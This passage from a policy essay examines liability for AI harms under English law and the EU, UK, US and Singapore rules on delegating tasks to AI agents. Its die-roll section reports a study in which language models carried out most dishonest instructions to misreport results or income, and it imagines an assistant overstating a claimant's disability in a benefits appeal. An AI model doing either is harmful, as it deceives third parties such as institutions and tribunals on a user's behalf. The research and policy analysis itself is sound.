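Part of this gap seems reasonable. Newspapers and campaigners try to change people's minds every day, and a general right to damages for being persuaded would threaten free speech. A narrower rule against undisclosed paid persuasion would be easier to defend.

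### Which gaps the courts could close

Wiggin quotes the institute's view that what legal coverage exists is "an awkward fit with real-world protection, clouded by uncertainty". Smakman gives six reasons for this: the thresholds, the lack of evidence, the undefined standard of care, the harms that existing rules don't recognise, the absence of UK legislation aimed at AI, and the burden on users to spot problems themselves.

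The lack of an AI statute matters least, since general rules can apply to new technology. Courts could define the standard of care once suitable cases reach them. Getting better evidence would probably require legislation, such as a duty on developers to keep records and disclose them after an injury. Parliament or ministers would also have to change most of the thresholds. The unrecognised harms are the hardest to address, because judges are unlikely to create a new basis for damages for a loss of independent judgement.

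The burden on users is also awkward because the more they trust an assistant, the less likely they are to notice a problem and the easier it is for a defendant to call them careless.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's answer

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached a much more optimistic conclusion in its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* describes the Taskforce as an industry-led initiative that promotes the use of English law for technology. Whittaker was a member of the expert group that supported the Statement. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the Statement is not binding, but courts have widely cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

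Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, cover only harm that nobody set out to cause. They start from the fact that an AI system is not a legal person, so it can't be liable for anything. Nor can a company be liable for an AI's wrongs in the way an employer is for an employee's. Liability has to fall on the people and companies around the system. Contracts will usually settle which of them pays, and where there is no contract the main route is negligence. On Whittaker's account, the likely results are:

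- a careless user of AI is liable for foreseeable harm;
- a developer of a narrowly targeted application is liable too;
- a developer of a general-purpose foundation model usually isn't liable for uses that it could not foresee or that had too little testing;
- an organisation that holds out a chatbot as communicating on its behalf is generally liable for negligent misrepresentations.

This would help the tenant against the centre and probably against the firm that built the assistant, but not against the company that supplied the underlying model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised a similar result, in which large developers pass liability to weaker organisations.

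The Taskforce also offers some help with the wellbeing scenario. Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's failure, which is hard to answer when a person's health is declining for several reasons. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final Statement says more than the draft about an alternative test, under which a court asks whether the defendant materially contributed to the damage.

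The Taskforce accepts that strict liability, which holds a producer liable for a defective product without proof of fault, has a gap. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 typically covers AI only when it is part of a tangible product. Most assistants are pure software, so the Act typically doesn't cover them. The Law Commission published *Product liability*, a consultation paper on reforming these rules, in October 2026, and responses are due by 14 January 2027.

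Hausfeld's *Old Law, New Tech* lists the damage that the Act covers as death, personal injury and damage to private property. Including software in the Act might therefore help a user who became seriously ill, but it would not help the saver, the tenant or the companion's user unless Parliament also widened the kinds of damage covered.

### Careless use of AI and failure to use it

Professionals must exercise the skill and care ordinarily expected of competent members of their profession. Under this standard, the Taskforce says, a lawyer or doctor could be negligent if they chose an unsuitable AI model, didn't investigate it properly before use, or failed to check its output. The Taskforce says they could also be negligent if they didn't use AI when a competent colleague would have.

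English courts will probably be slow to hold professionals liable for failing to use AI. Under the usual test, professionals are generally not negligent if a responsible body of their peers would have acted as they did. A radiologist who reads scans without AI is therefore fairly safe from liability while a respectable minority still works that way. Guidance from a professional body recommending AI could lead courts to impose liability sooner, since they take such guidance into account.

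The duty to use AI could also make the duty to check it harder to meet. If doctors who rely on a tool become worse at spotting its mistakes, a hospital that adopts it to meet the standard of care will need other ways to catch errors. Neither duty protects someone who consulted an assistant directly, because no professional was involved.

### How far the two analyses conflict

The Taskforce found English law largely adequate when it asked whether legal principles can supply an answer when AI causes harm. AWO found "no meaningful protection" because it asked whether the harmed person would actually obtain redress. Even if a legal principle fits the tenant's claim perfectly, she can still end up with nothing because the claim costs more to prove than it is worth.

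The Taskforce also left out several areas of law that the scenarios involve. It excluded competition claims and data protection, although data protection gives the companion's user their best chance of compensation. It excluded the formation of contracts, so the Statement doesn't settle whether a user must pay for something their assistant bought against their wishes. The Statement also doesn't cover public authorities' use of AI, so it wouldn't apply to the tenant's case if the council itself had run the assistant that misled her.

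The main disagreement is over how much uncertainty is tolerable. The Taskforce treats the flexibility of negligence as a strength. In *AI liability*, A&O Shearman says it expects courts to adapt existing rules incrementally, by analogy, but they can do so only if someone brings the cases. According to the Law Gazette, the Taskforce observed that negligence principles do not appear to have been applied to AI failures so far. People who stand to recover only about £1,350 have little reason to sue first, so disputes between companies may shape the law long before a consumer's claim does.

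The two bodies also treat causation differently. The Taskforce sees no particular difficulty in general with applying the "but for" test to AI, although it accepts that opaque decision-making presents some of the hardest problems. Opacity is a practical obstacle for AWO's claimants from the start, because they can't get the evidence a court would need to apply the test.

The Taskforce is more convincing when a business or professional stands behind the assistant, and AWO is more convincing when a user deals directly with a general-purpose one. Two parliamentary committees have since agreed with the institute about redress. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" in September 2026. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework for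 AI safety. That report is mainly about the most powerful models, so it supports the institute's view of everyday assistants less strongly.

### Harms that neither analysis shows the law to cover

The clearest omission from the four scenarios is deskilling, one of the institute's eight risks. If a doctor who has lost the skill to find polyps misses one, the patient may have a claim for the resulting injury, but the doctor would struggle to claim for the lost skill itself. A trainee who never acquired the skill would find it even harder to claim, with no earlier ability to compare against.

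The shift in a user's politics has no clear remedy in AWO's analysis, and the Taskforce's account of negligence doesn't supply one. The same is true of emotional dependence and social withdrawal that don't amount to a psychiatric illness.

The law may cover market distortion, but neither analysis tests this. The money scenario concerns the buyer's loss, not the rival bank's, and the Taskforce excluded competition claims. Harm from market distortion is also usually spread across many people who each lose a little. If ten million savers each lost £20 a year because their assistants favoured banks that paid commission, they would lose £200 million in total, but none would have a good reason to sue alone. English law lets one representative claim for a whole class without each member signing up, but mainly in competition cases.

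## Rules for delegating tasks to AI

Rules on delegation specify which tasks people may hand to an AI system, which systems may take them on, and who has to check the result. They apply before any damage is done, unlike compensation, which comes afterward, if at all. One reason to want such rules is that people seem to behave less honestly when a machine acts for them.

### The die-roll experiment

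*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants see a die roll in private and earn as many US cents as the number they report. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a six earns 60. Cheating on this task predicts real behaviour such as fare-dodging.

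The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participants themselves | About 95% |
| A machine, told which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on an honest, a partly inflated or an all-sixes dataset that the participant chose | About 50% |
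| A machine, given a goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, produced almost the same rates. This time participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did.

Someone writing rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a 6 when the die shows a 1, while someone turning a dial can ask for profit without specifying a false report. Random assignment makes the first study good evidence that the way people give instructions affects their honesty. The size of the effect is less certain because participants could gain only about 25 cents by cheating, and a dial marked "profit" may have suggested cheating to some of them, although different labels gave similar results.

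In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating on the die rolls, and they asked machines for no more cheating than they asked of human agents. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of fully dishonest instructions, even though refusing cost them money, while on the die rolls GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Compliance was lower in a second task, which involved under-reporting income for tax, but all four models still carried out most of the dishonest instructions.

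Warnings reduced the cheating. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's message. This is discouraging, because nobody can write a separate ban for every task. All four models are old by late 2026, and current ones may refuse more often. The dial result doesn't depend on the models, since it measures what people ask for.

Köbis and colleagues propose that people should always have the option of doing a task themselves, perhaps as the default. They also want developers to avoid interfaces that let users claim not to know how the machine will interpret an instruction, and they call for social and regulatory oversight alongside technical safeguards. In DeepMind's 2024 list, dishonest delegation would fall under conflict with society's interests, because it benefits the user by harming someone else.

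### What makes a task safe to hand over

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists eleven features of a task that should affect whether and how to delegate it. The two most useful are probably verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) and reversibility (how far they can undo it). For example, a user can discard an email that an AI has drafted but can't undo sending it.

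Three others matter a good deal for personal tasks:

- criticality, or how bad a failure would be;
- contextuality, or how much background the assistant needs, including private information;
- subjectivity, or how far success is a matter of preference.

The remaining six are complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, the resources the task needs and the limits on how it may be done.

If nobody can check a task as a whole, the person delegating it should split it until each part is small enough to check. An agent can have standing permission for routine, reversible work. For critical work, it should get access only when needed and only for as long as the task lasts, with a person's approval where appropriate. Very simple tasks don't need most of these precautions, because the checking would take more effort than the task is worth.

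When agents pass work to other agents, the user can't follow every step. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. They also warn against making someone nominally responsible for decisions they can't really control.

Human reviewers who get too many approval requests start approving them without thinking, so Tomašev and colleagues propose asking for approval only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. If a company runs a thousand agents that each complete one task a minute, and only 1% of the tasks need approval, a single reviewer still gets ten requests a minute and has six seconds for each.

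The paper proposes rules but reports no test of whether they reduce harm. It doesn't say how to weigh the features when they conflict. Much of it concerns future markets in which agents bid for work under automated contracts. The list of features is still useful for ordinary tasks today.

### Drafting a benefits appeal

Suppose a man in England is refused Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and wants to appeal to a tribunal. He has no adviser, so he asks an AI assistant to write the appeal most likely to win.

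That instruction is close to the "profit" end of the dial. The assistant might write that he can't walk 20 metres, when on most days he can walk 50. He didn't ask for a lie and may not notice it before he signs. It would be better for him to tell the assistant to use only the facts he provides and to ask about anything missing.

He would also do better to split the task.

| Step | Can he check it? | Can he undo it? | How to hand it over |
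|---|---|---|---|
| Find the deadline | Yes, against the decision letter | Often not, if he misses it | The assistant finds it and he checks |
| Pick out relevant medical evidence | Mostly | He can't take back private data once he has shared it | Give access only to the letters it needs |
| Match his difficulties to the legal criteria | Not easily | Yes, until he sends the appeal | The assistant drafts, and an adviser reviews if he can find one |
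| Describe how his condition affects him | Yes, and only he can | Yes, until he sends it | He gives the account and the assistant tidies the wording |
| Send the appeal | Yes | Not reliably | He reads it all and sends it himself |

He is least able to check the legal argument. But this kind of tribunal looks into the facts itself, so a clumsy argument will probably do less damage than a false statement about his health. If he can get only half an hour of an adviser's time, the adviser should spend it on the criteria and on whether the appeal could put any existing award at risk.

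No rule requires any of this of a private individual. The rules that exist mostly bind the companies that supply or deploy AI.

### Rules against manipulation and steering

The broadest binding rule is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has applied since February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

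The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what the experiments on shopping assistants found. A chatbot that persuades someone to buy a sponsored e-book has probably not harmed them significantly. A companion app that pressed a lonely user to hand over their savings would be much more likely to meet the requirement.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a rule with a lower threshold. Article 10 of its Digital Fairness Act would forbid any trader to run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases that affect much of the EU. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal. If they adopt it as drafted, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force.

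Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, including certain AI interactions. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), it would largely require companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects a repeat of cookie banners, which frustrated people until their frustration became an argument against the privacy rules themselves.

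The proposal also covers AI agents that act for consumers. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people well in that area.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law, has relied on existing rules. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does, just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. It advises them to train and test the agent, have a person check its decisions, and fix problems quickly. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but the consumer law behind it is, and businesses that break that law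 can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

This partly answers Köbis and colleagues' worry about deniability, at least for businesses. A firm that tells its agent to maximise sales can't escape responsibility by saying it never told the agent to mislead anyone.

The CMA gives the example of a service whose agent finds the cheapest deals. The service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. An assistant that earned a commission by moving someone's savings to the first bank it found, without telling them so, would fail on all three points. But disclosure may not protect the saver much. In the e-book experiment, "Sponsored" labels made little difference to what people chose.

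### Rules on therapy and companionship

Illinois has the clearest rule about which tasks a person may delegate. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It then divides up the therapist's work:

- AI may do administrative work such as scheduling and billing, while the therapist remains responsible;
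- AI may draft treatment plans or recommendations only if the therapist reviews and approves them;
- AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate with clients therapeutically or detect their emotions.

Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The division roughly fits the features Tomašev and colleagues describe, since a wrongly scheduled appointment is easy to notice and correct, while a bad reply to a suicidal client may be hard to notice or correct.

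The law applies only to services offered as therapy, so it would probably not cover a general-purpose assistant such as Claude, even when emotionally attached users treat it as a substitute therapist. A developer might also avoid the law by calling its product "wellness" support, much as it might avoid the UK's medical device rules.

California took a different approach with SB 243, in force since January 2026, which allows companion chatbots under certain conditions. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is AI. The operator must also have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to crisis services. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors that they are talking to AI and should take a break. A person injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses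 or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The right to sue is valuable because the claimant doesn't have to establish a new duty of care, which is a major obstacle in the English scenarios. The break reminder looks weaker because it doesn't cover adults, and a teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every night might never see one.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes it as guidance for organisations on deploying agents responsibly (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

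Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's powers in advance, decide which steps need human approval, apply technical controls and prepare the agent's users. It is the official measure closest to Tomašev and colleagues' approach, because organisations start with the task and then decide which checks it needs.

The table sorts the measures by the kind of risk they address.

| Category | Binding rules | Proposals and guidance |
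|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | EU AI Act, if significant harm is likely; UK consumer law | Digital Fairness Act; CMA guidance |
| Market distortion | UK consumer law, for misled buyers; competition law, for some price coordination | Digital Fairness Act, for some personalised pricing |
| Professional standards | Illinois, for therapy | None aimed at this |
| Emotional dependence | California, in part | Digital Fairness Act's off switch |
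| Agents' unchecked errors | UK consumer law, if a business's agent misleads customers | CMA and Singapore guidance on human checks |
| Deskilling | None | Singapore |

The binding rules mostly cover cases where somebody deceives, exploits or fails to protect a person, and they cover much less of the harm that builds up with everyone's consent.

### No binding rule on deskilling

None of the binding measures requires anyone to preserve a skill. Among the voluntary measures, only Singapore's framework addresses this. *When AI Starts Acting*, a commentary from the technology firm Code Partners, reports that the framework suggests organisations deliberately maintain foundational skills when agents take over entry-level tasks. Junior staff learn by doing those tasks, so the suggestion would mainly help prevent upskilling inhibition.

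The closest binding rules on delegating tasks to AI are the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must design the systems so that overseers can stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties, which were originally due to start in August 2026. Even once they apply, they would not explicitly require a hospital to test whether its doctors can still work without the system.

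A stronger rule could require people to practise regularly. US pilots can't carry passengers unless they have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. A medical regulator could similarly require a minimum number of unaided examinations each year. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a delegation system occasionally gives people work the AI could have done and gives junior staff tasks just beyond their current ability.

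The mixed evidence from colonoscopy may not yet justify making practice without AI compulsory for experienced doctors, who might miss more adenomas in the patients they examine without it. The case is better for trainees, because the evidence of lost learning is stronger and teaching hospitals already decide which cases they see. Without waiting for a law, employers could adopt the separate safeguards that La Malfa and colleagues propose for automation and augmentation.

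### Rules that match a taxonomy without citing one

Most of the measures in the table did not originate in the taxonomies. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act banned subliminal manipulation in April 2021, three years before DeepMind's paper. The Digital Fairness Act grew out of a 2024 review of EU consumer law. Singapore's framework builds on one the government introduced in 2020, and neither the Illinois nor the California statute cites a taxonomy of assistant risks.

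The CMA comes closest to matching one of the taxonomies. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the report it published with its guidance, covers steering, errors, over-reliance, lock-in and collusion between pricing agents. These risks overlap heavily with the Ada Lovelace Institute's list from a few months earlier, but the report's three footnotes cite only an AI textbook, a law firm's article and an IBM survey.

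The overlap is mild evidence that these risks are worth taking seriously, since people with different jobs arrived at similar lists. It doesn't show that taxonomies influence legislation. Legislation has also influenced taxonomies. For example, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* took its scope from the AI Act.

### The case against regulating early

The CMA argues that "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" would be wrong for the UK because it could hold back innovation and growth. *Agentic AI and consumers* explains that comparing tariffs, cancelling subscriptions and pursuing complaints take time and effort, and that the households that can spare the least tend to get the worst deals. An agent that did this work reliably would help those households most. Most consumer agents are still narrow and cautious, so a strict rule now might prevent better ones from appearing.

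This argument is serious, especially for the man with the benefits appeal. A licensed-only rule could leave him to write the appeal alone, and even a rule that required expensive checks could make help too expensive for him. Tomašev and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that without a minimum standard, safe agents will become a luxury and poorer users will get the unreliable ones. Both outcomes are plausible, and which is worse depends on how much the checks cost and how many errors they prevent.

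The argument is much weaker against rules that impose little burden. Requiring an agent to get confirmation before it sends an appeal or moves someone's savings adds a few seconds, and the CMA itself recommends mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions. Requiring a company to disclose its commissions doesn't deprive users of a useful service. The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent consumer losses of €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time, but the Commission is proposing the law, and the estimate covers far more than AI.

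Reversibility matters for rules as well as tasks. A government can repeal a ban, but it can't give back the help people went without in the meantime. The effects of waiting to regulate can be just as hard to undo if a generation of trainees never learns to work without AI. Early rules are therefore easiest to justify when they impose little burden and the harm they are meant to prevent would be lasting, and hardest to justify when they take away a service people can't replace.

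Regulators could also test some rules before imposing them on everyone. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred making such features opt-in, but people who answer consultations are not typical users. A company could turn the features off for a random half of its users and count how many turned them back on. Companies routinely run tests like this to increase engagement, so the main obstacle is that few would choose to run this one.
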